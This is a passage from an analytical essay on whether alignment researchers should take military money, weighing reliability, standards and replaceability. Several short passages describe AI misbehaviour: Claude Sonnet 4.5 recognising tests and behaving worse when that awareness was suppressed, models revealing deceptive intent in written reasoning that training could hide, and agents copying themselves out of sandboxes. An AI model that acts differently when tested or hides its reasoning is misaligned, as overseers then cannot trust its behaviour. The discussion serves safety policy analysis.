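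AE Studio's argument also assumes that the military will reject unreliable systems. Recent policy makes this doubtful. In its AI strategy of January 2026, which CNAS quotes, the Pentagon accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June commits the government to giving national security staff the most capable models "without delay". A client in such a hurry may still want reliability, but it has less reason to wait for it. It will also care more about some failures than others, because an army suffers directly when its weapons kill its own soldiers and much less when they kill civilians in another country.

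The Pentagon's haste weakens both AE Studio's case and Krueger's. If the armed forces refuse to field unreliable systems, their requirements will bring money into alignment, and successful research will lead them to use AI much more widely. If they field unreliable systems anyway, their requirements won't do much for alignment, but making the systems more reliable won't increase their use much either. Among AICRAFT's defenders, AE Studio said that the military can't field unreliable systems, while the sharper commenter said that it will build them regardless. Both could be right about different systems, because an army may insist on proof before it lets AI launch missiles and ask for very little before it lets AI summarise intelligence.

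### Standards

A client can also lower its standards by borrowing the vocabulary of AI safety. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that this is already happening in defence. In traditional safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from a particular use of a technology, and engineers then have to show that the system stays within that threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West trace this approach to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He thought that experts in a democracy should measure the risk but not decide how much of it was acceptable.

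Engineers often express such thresholds as safety integrity levels. At level 1, a system may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed. At level 4, the strictest, it may fail at most 0.01% of those times. The improved targeting system in the example above, which fails 0.5% of the time, would reach only level 2.

Engineers show that a system meets its safety threshold with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies have changed what the term means. They criticise Google DeepMind, for example, for using safety cases to set a threshold rather than to show that a system meets an existing one. They make a similar complaint about red-teaming, which in computer security means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds, but in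 AI has come to mean prompting a model to see whether it produces something harmful. Such prompting can reveal problems, but it can't establish that a system is safe enough to choose military targets, just as aviation regulators can't certify a vehicle without knowing whether it is an airliner or a helicopter.

An official responsible for risk may recognise the words and assume the system has passed the older, stricter process. An alignment researcher could contribute to this without making a false claim, by supplying a test that the client then treats as proof of safety. Khlaaf and Myers West add that military standards influence civilian ones, so a lower threshold in defence could later affect policing or energy.

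Khlaaf and Myers West cite Task Force Lima as one example. The Pentagon set it up to work out how to evaluate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. They say the task force evaluated general capabilities when it should have built on traditional safety practice, and that its work ended with a new unit for rapid experimentation. This is good evidence that the Pentagon departed from its older methods, but weaker evidence that AI safety research was the reason, because the Pentagon might have skipped those methods anyway to save time.

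Khlaaf and Myers West are also too dismissive in treating worries about a model's own aims as speculative. CNAS cites misalignment tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, indicated over 80% of the time that it might be in a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, the model behaved worse. Traditional missile testing doesn't have to account for such awareness, so a client that relied only on traditional methods could approve a model that behaves well in tests but badly in use.

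The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* is more favourable to benchmarks, arguing that they can screen out poor military systems and expose risky behaviour before deployment. But the tests it describes are run in realistic conditions and match the needs of a mission. Khlaaf and Myers West object mainly to general tests used in place of such specific ones, so the two positions are closer than they look. A researcher can reduce the danger by stating exactly which use a test covers and not calling the result a safety case.

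### The case for engaging with the military

People who argue for engaging with the military usually start by assuming that states will field AI systems anyway. If so, it is better that the systems fail less often. CNAS recalls that in 1991 a software error stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. In 2003, Patriot systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. The people who built and operated the Patriots did not want these deaths, and someone who opposed both wars could still have been glad to make the systems more reliable. CNAS credits such accidents with prompting decades of investment in testing, which has worked reasonably well for conventional software.

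Misaligned AI could fail in worse ways. A targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things may only get better at finding them as it becomes more capable. A system that has learned to win battles without regard to escalation might turn a small conflict into a large one. People on both sides of a war have an interest in preventing that, so safety research could be worth doing even for a client whose cause is bad.

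Another hope is that officials who understand the risk will act on it. CNAS gives an example of how their understanding could matter. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this sometimes reveals an intention to deceive. An official who knows little about alignment might penalise contractors whenever such reasoning appears. The contractors could then train their models not to write it down, which would hide the problem without solving it. An official who knew this could write better rules. In a LessWrong discussion of whether the US military should take extinction risk from AI seriously, one reader favoured more contact so that programme managers and analysts would learn the basic research and decide when an AI system needs oversight like that for nuclear technology. The reader thought the danger of officials misunderstanding the message should be managed and was not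 a reason to give up.

Others in that discussion were less hopeful. One cited Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, a 1966 book on how states bargain with threats. If powerful American officials visibly care about preventing some disaster, rival governments can threaten to cause it to extract concessions. Another reader was as afraid of aligned AGI as of unaligned AGI, and described one aligned with the US army as "only really bad", meaning that it would be better than one aligned with China. Officials who are correctly warned that AI could soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity might also wrongly conclude that their own country has to build it first.

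Even a client that takes reliability seriously may disagree with its supplier about what to do. The Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $200 million with Anthropic in July 2025. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026), by February 2026 defence officials were threatening to designate the company a supply chain risk. CNAS attributes the dispute partly to disagreement over how to handle reliability and alignment in military systems. An assessment of safety research for the military should therefore ask both whether officials understand the problem and whether they prefer a solution that makes people outside the military safer.

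### Which results depend most on the client

Methods for steering a system depend most on the client, because they make the system do what someone wants. The AI Forge guide calls for ways to correct an AI agent during an operation, such as by overriding its instructions or altering its internal activity. A client could use the same controls to stop an agent from attacking a hospital or to make it resume the attack. Alignment methods can also be marketed directly to the military. AE Studio advertises that one of its methods, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, is "awardable" on a Pentagon procurement marketplace, although that doesn't mean anyone has bought it.

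The value of containment research depends somewhat less on the client. A sandbox is an environment that limits what an AI agent can reach and do. According to the guide, researchers should design sandboxes on the assumption that the agent inside may not be trustworthy. If a sandbox stops an agent from copying itself onto other computers, people everywhere benefit, no matter who was running the agent. The main worry is that a client with a good sandbox will run agents it would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

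The value of a test, such as the one for hidden objectives, depends a lot on whether the client acts on bad results. An army that withdraws every system that fails will prevent accidents, but if it waives the failures and treats each pass as permission for wider use, it may cause more accidents than it would have without the test. A researcher can learn something about this in advance by asking who has the authority to stop a deployment and whether they have ever done so.

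Research that helps outsiders check on AI developers depends less on any one client. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect measures such as independent risk assessments before deployment to reduce both misalignment and misuse. A method that lets an inspector examine a model serves this purpose if the developer must give the inspector access.

Who the client is probably matters least for published evidence of what can go wrong. One commenter on Critch's post considered such work generally very positive, citing a demonstration that people could remove the safeguards from a Llama model and evaluations of whether models have dangerous capabilities. Another replied that much of the benefit came from publication. If only a disreputable company had the results, it could use them to remove the safeguards itself. An army that commissioned the demonstration and classified it would likewise learn how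 to remove the safeguards, and nobody else would be warned.

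## Whether the work would be done anyway

The commenter who defended AICRAFT thought that refusing military work backfires. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The military will build AI systems whether or not careful researchers help.
2. If careful researchers decline, less careful ones will do the work.
3. So careful researchers make the outcome worse by declining.

This argument appeals to *replaceability*, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if one declined. Politicians have long defended arms exports in a similar way. In July 2002 Tony Blair, then British prime minister, said that closing Britain's defence industry would mean that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply" (quoted in Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will*). Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument and thinks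 it will often fail to justify sales to oppressive regimes. The commenter's claim that refusing does damage takes more evidence to establish than Blair's claim that refusing would change nothing.

### Whether the military would go ahead

The US military will almost certainly build AI systems. But if a researcher turns down a particular project, the military might build that system later, build a worse version, or not build it at all. The arms trade is similar. Even if another firm is ready to sell to an oppressive government, each extra seller can push the price down, so the government may end up with more weapons than if one firm had stayed out.

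AE Studio's pitch implies that the six researchers would affect how much of this work the military does, since the company hopes successful pilots will lead to more government spending. AE Studio meant this as a reason to join, but someone who fears what a military will do with obedient systems could treat it as a reason to refuse.

"The work" is also ambiguous. If the researcher with the test for hidden objectives withdraws, AE Studio can give her place to someone else, and six sprints will still go ahead. But the new person will bring a different idea, so perhaps nobody will build her test.

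### Who would take the place

If a researcher turns down the position, it will probably go to the next-best applicant, and nothing in the argument shows that this applicant is less careful. Being careful about running experiments is different from being careful about who will use the results. If she refuses because she fears misuse, her replacement will tend to fear it less, but may run experiments just as rigorously. This difference in attitude matters most if the position comes with some influence over the client, such as a chance to negotiate the right to publish. A researcher who works four hours over two weeks probably won't have much influence.

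A less able replacement isn't always worse for the world. The better researcher should take the job if the main danger is that the system goes out of control, but her skill could increase the harm if the main danger is that the client gets exactly what it wants.

### Beans and torturers

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) starts with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover separates this excuse from a second one, that one person's contribution is too small to matter, and tests the second with a story about bandits.

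A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred unarmed people are having lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. The next week, the bandits have moral qualms. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and nobody can notice the pleasure of eating a single bean, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers again lose their whole lunch and each bandit eats a hundred beans, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any one villager.

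Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the harm that many such acts do together, which he calls the principle of divisibility. Each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total, which is one lunch. The principle applies where harm is a matter of degree, but not where there is a sharp cut-off, as in an election, because an extra vote for a candidate who is already a thousand votes ahead doesn't affect who wins.

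Parfit (1984) describes a similar case in *Reasons and Persons*. In the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers has his own victim and turns a switch a thousand times on an instrument attached to that victim. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but the turns together cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand instruments. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, though no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thinks that each of these *harmless torturers* acts as wrongly as he did in the Bad Old Days. Even if an act harms nobody by itself, it can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

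A two-week sprint probably adds very little to what an army can do. But if a thousand such projects together let an army do something terrible, everyone who worked on one shares responsibility, however small their project was. The same reasoning supports safety research, since a thousand minor improvements could prevent a disaster that none would have prevented alone.

Neither story involves a replacement, however. If one bandit stays home, every villager keeps a bean, but if another bandit takes his place, every villager still loses the whole lunch. Dividing up the harm then doesn't show what the first bandit achieved by staying away.

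Another of Parfit's cases comes closer. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, given what the other did, but both acted wrongly because together they killed him. Hiring differs from this case because the person who would otherwise have taken a researcher's job may only have applied for it. It is therefore odd to say that the two of them together caused harm. The researcher does form a group with her colleagues on the project, but whether the harm would have been avoided if all of them had declined depends on how many other people were ready to step in. Philosophers also disagree about whether consequentialists should judge acts in sets at all. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) cites an exchange on the question between Frank Jackson and Ben Eggleston.

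The supply of replacements is limited, though. Suppose 30 people could do a good job in AICRAFT's six places. If 24 of them refuse, AE Studio can still fill every place, but if a 25th refuses, one place stays empty. Someone deciding whether to refuse rarely knows how many others have refused, so she has to allow for some chance that her refusal will leave a place empty. Parfit makes a similar point about voting. A vote in a large, closely fought American state might have one chance in a hundred million of deciding a presidential election, but voting can still be worth the trouble when the result affects two hundred million people.

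Glover's answer to the weapons scientist is mostly about side effects. If the scientist turns the job down, he can look for more useful research, while his replacement probably wasn't choosing jobs by their usefulness to society. Refusing on principle may also make such work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and it lets him campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he must keep deceiving people, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Some effects also reinforce themselves, which Glover calls spirals. For example, a small party that loses votes looks less likely to win, and so loses more. If each alignment researcher who takes DARPA's money makes it easier for the next to take it, the first six could matter disproportionately.

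Glover admits that side effects won't always settle the matter. The scientist might be too obscure to influence anybody, have a large family to support, and have almost no chance of another job. Glover also rejects the popular reply "What if everyone did that?" If "that" means taking the job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, everyone could do it without making the outcome worse. A consequentialist therefore has no objection to taking the job if the replacement would do the same work and there are no side effects.

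### The petrochemical engineer

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) uses replaceability to compare careers. His character Sophie could work for a charity and save ten lives a week. If she didn't take the job, someone slightly less efficient might save nine, so by taking it she would save only one extra life a week. If she instead took a lucrative job and gave away most of her salary, almost all of her donations would be additional, because the person she displaced would probably have donated very little.

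MacAskill then defends some careers that people consider unethical, among which he counts jobs in the arms industry. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, total emissions needn't rise, since someone else would have taken the job, and she may find ways to lower them because she cares about the climate. In MacAskill's view, even the people whom climate change harms most would want her to take the job if they knew all this. Rorvig's analogy used the same industry to make the opposite point.

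MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than his replacement would have, but an alignment researcher on a military project is supposed to make the client's systems work better. If the client is the danger, the comparison with Schindler supports joining only if the researcher plans to do the job badly.

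MacAskill's argument also applies poorly to AICRAFT because most of the good that Sophie does in her controversial career comes from her donations. An AICRAFT researcher receives $1,000, so nearly all the good must come from the research. The researcher is more like Sophie the charity worker, whose contribution MacAskill lowered from ten lives saved to one because someone else would have done most of the job.

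80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, promoted this kind of reasoning but partly retracted it in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It apologised for having sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view, including in partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. An employer may not find anyone else suitable at the same salary, or the top candidate may be much better than the next one. The person who misses out will also do something else, which has its own effects. Replaceability shows that someone's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not by how much, so a very harmful job may still do great harm even after allowing for replaceability.

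### Counting both researchers

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to take a place on a military safety project, and one other person would take it if she declined. The effects on that person if she accepts are easy to forget. The units of safety below are invented.

| | She accepts | She declines |
|---|---|---|
| Her work | 10, on the project | 6, elsewhere |
| The replacement's work | 5, elsewhere | 7, on the project |
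| Total | 15 | 13 |

She would produce 10 units on the project, but her decision to accept is worth only 2. If she compared herself with her replacement, as Sophie did, she would get 10 − 7 = 3. That is too high because it leaves out what each would do elsewhere. If she accepts, she gives up 6 units of other work and her replacement produces only 5 elsewhere, which reduces the 3 to 2.

In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) objects to comparing only two people, because a replacement usually leaves another position, which someone else then fills. Suppose a third researcher would produce 4 units in the position the replacement left, and 3 otherwise. The total becomes 18 if the first researcher accepts and 17 if she declines, so accepting adds only 1 unit.

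The result also depends on the other inputs. If nobody would fill her place on the project, the original total for declining falls to 11, so accepting adds 4. But if she could produce 9 units elsewhere instead of 6, the total for declining rises to 16, and she should decline even though she is better at the job than her replacement. AICRAFT does well by this measure because a researcher who spends four hours on a sprint gives up almost none of her other work, much less than someone who leaves a university for a full-time job with a military contractor.

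So far the example has ignored harm. Suppose the project does 6 units of harm whoever works on it. The total falls to 9 if she accepts and 7 if she declines, so accepting is still worth 2. But suppose her skill makes the system more useful to a dangerous client, so that the project does 6 units of harm with her and 3 with her replacement. The total is then 9 if she accepts and 10 if she declines. The commenter's argument works when the harm is the same either way, but it can fail when better research makes the client more dangerous.

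### Whether safety researchers are harder to replace

If the military can easily find other people to build its AI systems, perhaps it can also find other people to make them safe. The commenter assumed that the building would continue without alignment researchers but that much of the safety work would not. This assumption matters, as Parfit's example of trapped miners shows. Four people standing on a platform can save a hundred miners, and four have already agreed to help. A fifth person who could save ten others elsewhere should go there instead, because joining the four would save nobody extra. If other competent people will do the Pentagon's safety research, a careful researcher is in the fifth person's position.

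The formula for the net reduction in risk multiplied both benefit and harm by c, the share of the work that would not happen otherwise. The commenter's argument requires this share to be larger for the benefit than for the harm. In the invented example of the military client, the expected benefit was 0.00004 and the expected harm 0.00005. If half of each depends on the researcher, she raises the probability of catastrophe by 5 in a million. If 80% of the benefit depends on her but only half of the harm does, she lowers it by 7 in a million.

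Such a gap is plausible for harms that come from building the system, since other engineers can build it without her, but much less plausible for harms that come from the safety research itself. If commanders hand over decisions to an AI system because her test led them to trust it, they would not have done so without the test. The harder she is to replace, the more of that harm depends on her too.

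Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that alignment researchers are harder to replace than builders. AE Studio designed AICRAFT around their scarcity. It looked for ideas that the researchers' employers or the usual funders wouldn't support, so the researchers it picks should be unusually hard to replace. The AI Forge guide's complaint about underfunding and CNAS's account of how competition holds back alignment work at AI companies also support this. But AE Studio was recruiting, and the guide invited researchers to work on the problems it described, so there was reason in both cases to stress the shortage.

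Other evidence suggests that more substitutes exist. The UK's AI Security Institute announced funding for 60 alignment projects, so a researcher who turns down DARPA funding may be able to pursue the same idea with civilian money. Critch also expected interpretability to be much less neglected by 2030. If he was right, interpretability researchers are becoming easier to replace. But that forecast dates from 2020, and a field can attract much more money and still have few people who can do the hardest work.

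A shortage of researchers doesn't automatically favour accepting military work, because other projects are short of researchers too. If nobody could replace a researcher on the project but she could produce 9 units elsewhere, accepting would raise the total only from 14 units to 15. The case for accepting depends on how much more she can do for this client than for another, and a national shortage of alignment researchers is weak evidence of that.

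None of this evidence measures how much worse the next applicant would be. AE Studio could supply some of this by reporting how many rejected applicants it would have been happy to take and how many of their ideas somebody tested anyway. It would need the same figures for engineers to compare the two groups.

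## What a funder changes in the research

In the comparison between the foundation and the military client, both got the same test for hidden objectives. But a funder can affect which questions researchers ask, what they find and publish, and what they are willing to say in public. Evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others. For example, a researcher might choose her own problem and report her results honestly but keep quiet about what her funder does elsewhere.

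### The mathematicians' dispute of 1986–87

*Forum on Military Funding of Mathematics* (Browder, Chandra and colleagues, 1987) contains the transcript of a panel at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Berkeley in August 1986, which debated whether mathematicians should take military money. The Pentagon's research budget had grown quickly under President Reagan, and DARPA had recently begun funding mathematics. Many scientists distrusted Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), a plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. Meanwhile, the NSF was turning away productive mathematicians for lack of money.

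William Browder, a topologist at Princeton, advised his colleagues to take defence money if it paid for research they wanted to do anyway, "with no strings attached". He thought that Congress was unlikely to give the NSF much more, and that defence grants came with better conditions than the NSF's. He also argued that people who disapprove of most military spending should be glad when some of it goes to something good.

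Robert Williams of Northwestern University had already done so. On the day he and a colleague learned that the NSF had turned down his department's request for $25,000, they decided to apply to DARPA. They got about $200,000 over three years and spent some $80,000 of it on a computer.

Michael Shub, who was about to join IBM, refused to apply for defence funding because he regarded all of it, even for basic research, as part of the arms race. He also feared for mathematics, because defence agencies have to justify their spending by its value for defence. Mathematicians don't usually judge mathematics that way, but Shub expected such standards to govern defence funding in the long run. As an example, he quoted an official report that praised new statistical methods for cutting the first round of test firings of the MX nuclear missile from 36 to 25 and saving an estimated $250 million.

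Shub also doubted that the money was additional, since the people who set budgets watch the total and might give the NSF less as the Pentagon gave more. His figures don't show whether this happened. Between 1982 and 1986, defence funding for academic mathematics rose from $23.3 million to $42.4 million. The NSF's contribution also rose, from $34.2 million to $57.2 million, though it might have risen faster without the defence money. In computer science, the NSF's share of funding fell from 61% in 1976 to 37% in 1985, while the Pentagon's grew from 30% to 53%.

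Morris Hirsch, a mathematician at Berkeley, agreed that military money had done mathematics no harm so far. He had once travelled to Germany under military orders to discuss topology with a professor in Bonn. But he expected much larger sums to have a different effect. He wanted mathematical societies to lobby for civilian funding, because individuals who refused military money might never be heard of again.

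Jagdish Chandra, who ran the Army Research Office's mathematics division, replied that his reviewers judged most proposals without knowing who had written them, and that researchers proposed their own ideas. He challenged the audience to name any mathematician his office had stopped from publishing. Nobody in the transcript names one. But Richard Karp, the computer scientist who chaired the panel, had already mentioned a few attempts by the SDI office and the National Security Agency to restrict unclassified results. Whether military funding came with such restrictions therefore depended on the agency.

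In *Military Funding in Mathematics*, a letter to the American Mathematical Society, William Thurston argued that military funding has effects even when the contract contains no restrictions. He disagreed with the many mathematicians who told themselves that taking the money kept it from being spent on bombs. The entire federal budget for mathematics was about 1/5000 of the military budget, or roughly the price of one fighter plane, so he thought the Pentagon would hardly miss it. In return, he argued, the Pentagon got access to the researchers' minds. He had noticed that he gave computer scientists a way of thinking more than any theorem, and he expected weapons makers to benefit in the same way.

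He also pointed to computer science as a warning. In the top four departments, average NSF support per faculty member in 1985 was $31,000, while support from the Department of Defense was $279,000, nine times as much. Thurston wrote that the military in effect owned such a department, and that it usually had the sense not to interfere but could whenever it wanted. A professor's contract may let her publish anything, but if nine-tenths of her group's money is up for renewal next year, she has a reason to avoid annoying the funder. These figures describe only the leading departments of one field, though, and mathematics still got most of its federal money from the NSF, so for mathematicians Thurston's warning was a prediction.

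In his letter, Thurston also explains why one person's grant can cause problems for her colleagues. If a department pools its grants, its students have to accept military money to stay. If it doesn't, students whose supervisors take military money are likely to get more support than the others. He still left the choice of which grants to accept to each person's conscience.

Peace Magazine's *Mathematicians Challenge Military Funding* reports that over 400 people co-sponsored two resolutions for the American Mathematical Society's January 1987 meeting. One sought a larger share of non-military funding and the other opposed involvement in SDI research, but neither called for an end to military funding. The society's *January 1987 Council Minutes* include a similar motion, which passed five to one with three abstentions. It said the society would not discourage members from joining any federal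 programme, but would neither encourage nor actively facilitate work on SDI. Rorvig's objection to AICRAFT was similar, because he mainly wanted safety forums to stop welcoming such calls.

Seth Shulman reported in *The Scientist* that the American Mathematical Society would ask its 20,000 members to vote on five motions. The members voted in January 1988, and the society's minutes from 1991 show that its council was still asking how the staff had carried out their decisions.

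### Which questions researchers ask

Scientists with military grants often say they are doing the same research they would have done with NSF money. Thurston thought this was clearly false of scientists as a group, because military priorities are so particular. It could still be true of each scientist. Suppose a hundred alignment researchers each have a favourite problem and none will change it for money. If a funder pays the twenty who work on controlling AI agents, and nobody pays the twenty who work on holding AI companies accountable, the field will do more work on control than on accountability, even though nobody has switched problems. So a researcher who truthfully reports that nobody told her what to study gives little evidence about whether the funder steers the field.

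Some researchers do change their minds. Hirsch described a mathematician deciding where to apply, who starts to wonder whether his work on dynamical systems might help to track missiles. Schedules can also influence which problems researchers choose. Karp said that DARPA expected researchers to meet defined milestones by fixed dates and might abruptly end a project that missed them, as it had with speech-understanding research about a decade earlier. Such deadlines favour problems that produce results quickly. AICRAFT's two-week sprints do too, whatever DARPA wants, because researchers can only enter ideas that engineers can test in two weeks.

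In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined the Pentagon's invitations to academics to apply for funding, looking for signs that it steers their research. They downloaded 46,175 funding calls from the US government's public database and kept the 9,292 from the Department of Defense. Keeping only the PDFs left 7,187 documents, issued between late 2007 and late 2023. They made the collection searchable, matched nearly identical titles to follow programmes from year to year, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. They used these tools to find documents, which they then read and interpreted themselves.

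Researchers found that calls for basic research proposals repeatedly steered applicants towards military aims. For instance, the 2024 Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship asks for "blue sky" research but requires it to relate to long-term national security needs. Its aims include training students for the defence workforce. In 2016, the fellowship's neuroscience topic included connecting brains to machines to help people recover from brain injuries. By 2024, the purpose was to connect soldiers to AI systems.

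Researchers also influence funders. Widder and colleagues noticed that techniques appeared in the calls shortly after becoming popular among academics. Until about 2020, the calls treated deep learning, the method behind most current AI, as unsuitable for military problems, and several forbade applicants to use it. So the Pentagon seems to have followed researchers in adopting deep learning, although it then offered them money to adapt it for war.

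A funding call shows what an agency wants, but not what researchers do with the money. An applicant may add a paragraph about battlefields and then do the research she had already planned. Widder and colleagues chose documents to illustrate a pattern, so their examples can't show how common or how strong the steering is. They call the analysis indicative and suggest studying the contracts as well. A stronger test would be to follow researchers who narrowly won or narrowly missed military grants and see whether the two groups' topics diverged.

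The historian Joy Rohde (2026) reports in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* that in 1949 the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied 96% of federal money for research in the physical sciences at American universities. By the mid-1960s, three-quarters of new physics PhDs specialised in nuclear or solid-state physics, the areas that national security agencies funded most generously. This fits the claim that funders steer fields but doesn't prove it, because both areas also had civilian uses that would have attracted students.

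Rohde also describes how researchers adapted their descriptions of their work to suit a funder. In the 1950s, the University of Michigan held a large military contract for combat surveillance and set aside $250,000 of it for basic research by its faculty. Psychologists presented their work on stress and group problem-solving as relevant to surveillance, and philosophers reworked their theories of logic to fit. Defence officials called this "painting projects blue". A funder has not steered research much if only the description changes, but these philosophers changed the theories themselves.

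A funder who steers research does harm only if the work displaced would have been more valuable. A defence agency that draws engineers towards alignment problems that companies neglect may therefore do good. The harm would come from neglecting problems that neither companies nor armies want solved. Critch rated accountability research as highly as interpretability research, but a defence agency has much less reason to pay for work on accountability.

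### Whether basic research is different

Vaiana defended AICRAFT by pointing out that it falls under the defence budget for basic research. The Pentagon divides its research and development spending into eight categories, and the first three cover science and early technology. The last column shows where work on hidden objectives might fit.

| Category | Name | What it pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
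| 6.1 | Basic research | Greater knowledge, with no specific application in mind | Studying why models acquire hidden objectives |
| 6.2 | Applied research | Knowledge that could meet a recognised need | Designing a test for models that plan supply routes |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Prototypes and trials in realistic conditions | Trying the test on a prototype planning system during an exercise |

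Widder and colleagues cite 2022 figures showing that basic research (6.1) and applied research (6.2) together got less than a tenth of the Pentagon's research and development money. Basic research got about a third as much as applied research, so it accounted for less than 2.5% of the total.

These categories describe the purpose of the spending at the time, and a 6.1 result can lead to a 6.2 project the next year. One Army call for basic research on the "Internet of Battlefield Things" included a route from the basic part to applied funding. Chandra told the Berkeley panel that the Pentagon supports only science with potential relevance to defence. An agency can therefore fund research without a specific application in mind and still expect to find one.

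Rohde traces such categories to Congress's attempts to address scientists' complaints that military sponsors kept too much knowledge secret. If she is right, the distinction was meant to protect openness and was never evidence that the research was harmless. Openness matters when judging risk because outsiders who can read about a method may have years to prepare for a distant military use, although every army can read about it too.

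Widder and colleagues think the label gives researchers "moral wiggle room", because it lets them treat their work as unconnected to war even though the funding calls draw them into planning for it. They conclude that Pentagon-funded academics must face how their work serves American military power.

The AI researcher Joanna Bryson, in *Why I took military funding*, also rejects the distinction, but does so to defend taking the money. In 2008, the Air Force's research office invited her to study cultural variation. A friend asked how she could do work that might affect where a bomb falls. Bryson replied that she published her AI software online and had no idea who used it, so her work might already be affecting that. The friend said angrily that she studied the evolution of language because it couldn't be used for anything good or bad, but Bryson's proposal was based on her own research into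 the same subject.

Bryson made her decision because American planners had made mistakes in Afghanistan and Iraq that led to many deaths, and they might have avoided some of those mistakes if they had understood other cultures better. She did not think all military work was acceptable, and had earlier taken a job in England largely because she was unwilling to seek American funding for battlefield robotics.

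Her reply to the friend is weaker than it seems because, although any useful research could be misused, some uses are much more likely than others. An air force that asks for a study of cultural variation is more likely to use it than a stranger is to use code found online. The argument about Afghanistan and Iraq is better because it concerns what this client would probably do with this study.

Widder and colleagues have the opposite difficulty. If a distant connection to the military is enough to implicate a researcher, it also implicates many people who have never taken military money, including everyone who publishes useful software. Widder and colleagues need a way to decide which connections matter, and the obvious one is to look at the likely uses, as Bryson did. The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust the American military with better knowledge, and calling the research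 basic doesn't settle it.

The label does seem to affect recruitment. Around 2020, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry about working on projects funded by the Pentagon. 38% felt positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. Respondents were more willing to take part if the money was solely for basic research. Yet the most common reasons for declining were discomfort with how the Pentagon would use the technology and worry about causing harm. Someone with those concerns should still ask what the research could lead to.

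### What researchers find and publish

Medical researchers have measured how funding affects findings far more thoroughly than anyone in AI. They usually compare trials funded by a drug or device manufacturer with other trials of similar products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 systematic review, covered 75 papers that made this kind of comparison. Together, those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

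| How industry-sponsored studies compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favoured the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Blinding was satisfactory | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

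A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would. For harms, the confidence interval, or range of plausible values, extends well below and above 1, so the review doesn't show whether sponsorship made any difference. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness but low for conclusions.

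The sponsored studies were more often properly blinded, meaning that patients or doctors didn't know who was getting which treatment, and the review found no difference on the other standard checks of study quality. But a company can still choose a question that favours its drug, such as how it compares with a weak rival, and then answer it carefully. Medical Xpress (2017) lists other ways sponsors can influence a study, including how they analyse the data, which results they report and how they present the conclusions.

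The standard checks miss whatever causes the difference, so knowing who sponsored a study still gives readers information that the checks don't. Part of the gap may be innocent, because companies may pay for trials mainly when a drug already looks promising. But that wouldn't explain why the conclusions of company-funded trials agreed less often with the trials' own results.

More recent evidence agrees. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92.1%), but in only 85 of 106 trials funded by industry and others together (about 80%). The evidence on laboratory research is less clear. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol,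 and found larger benefits in those without industry money. Even so, 18 of the 19 studies with industry money reached conclusions favourable to the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 without it. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that much less is known about funding's effect on basic science than on clinical trials.

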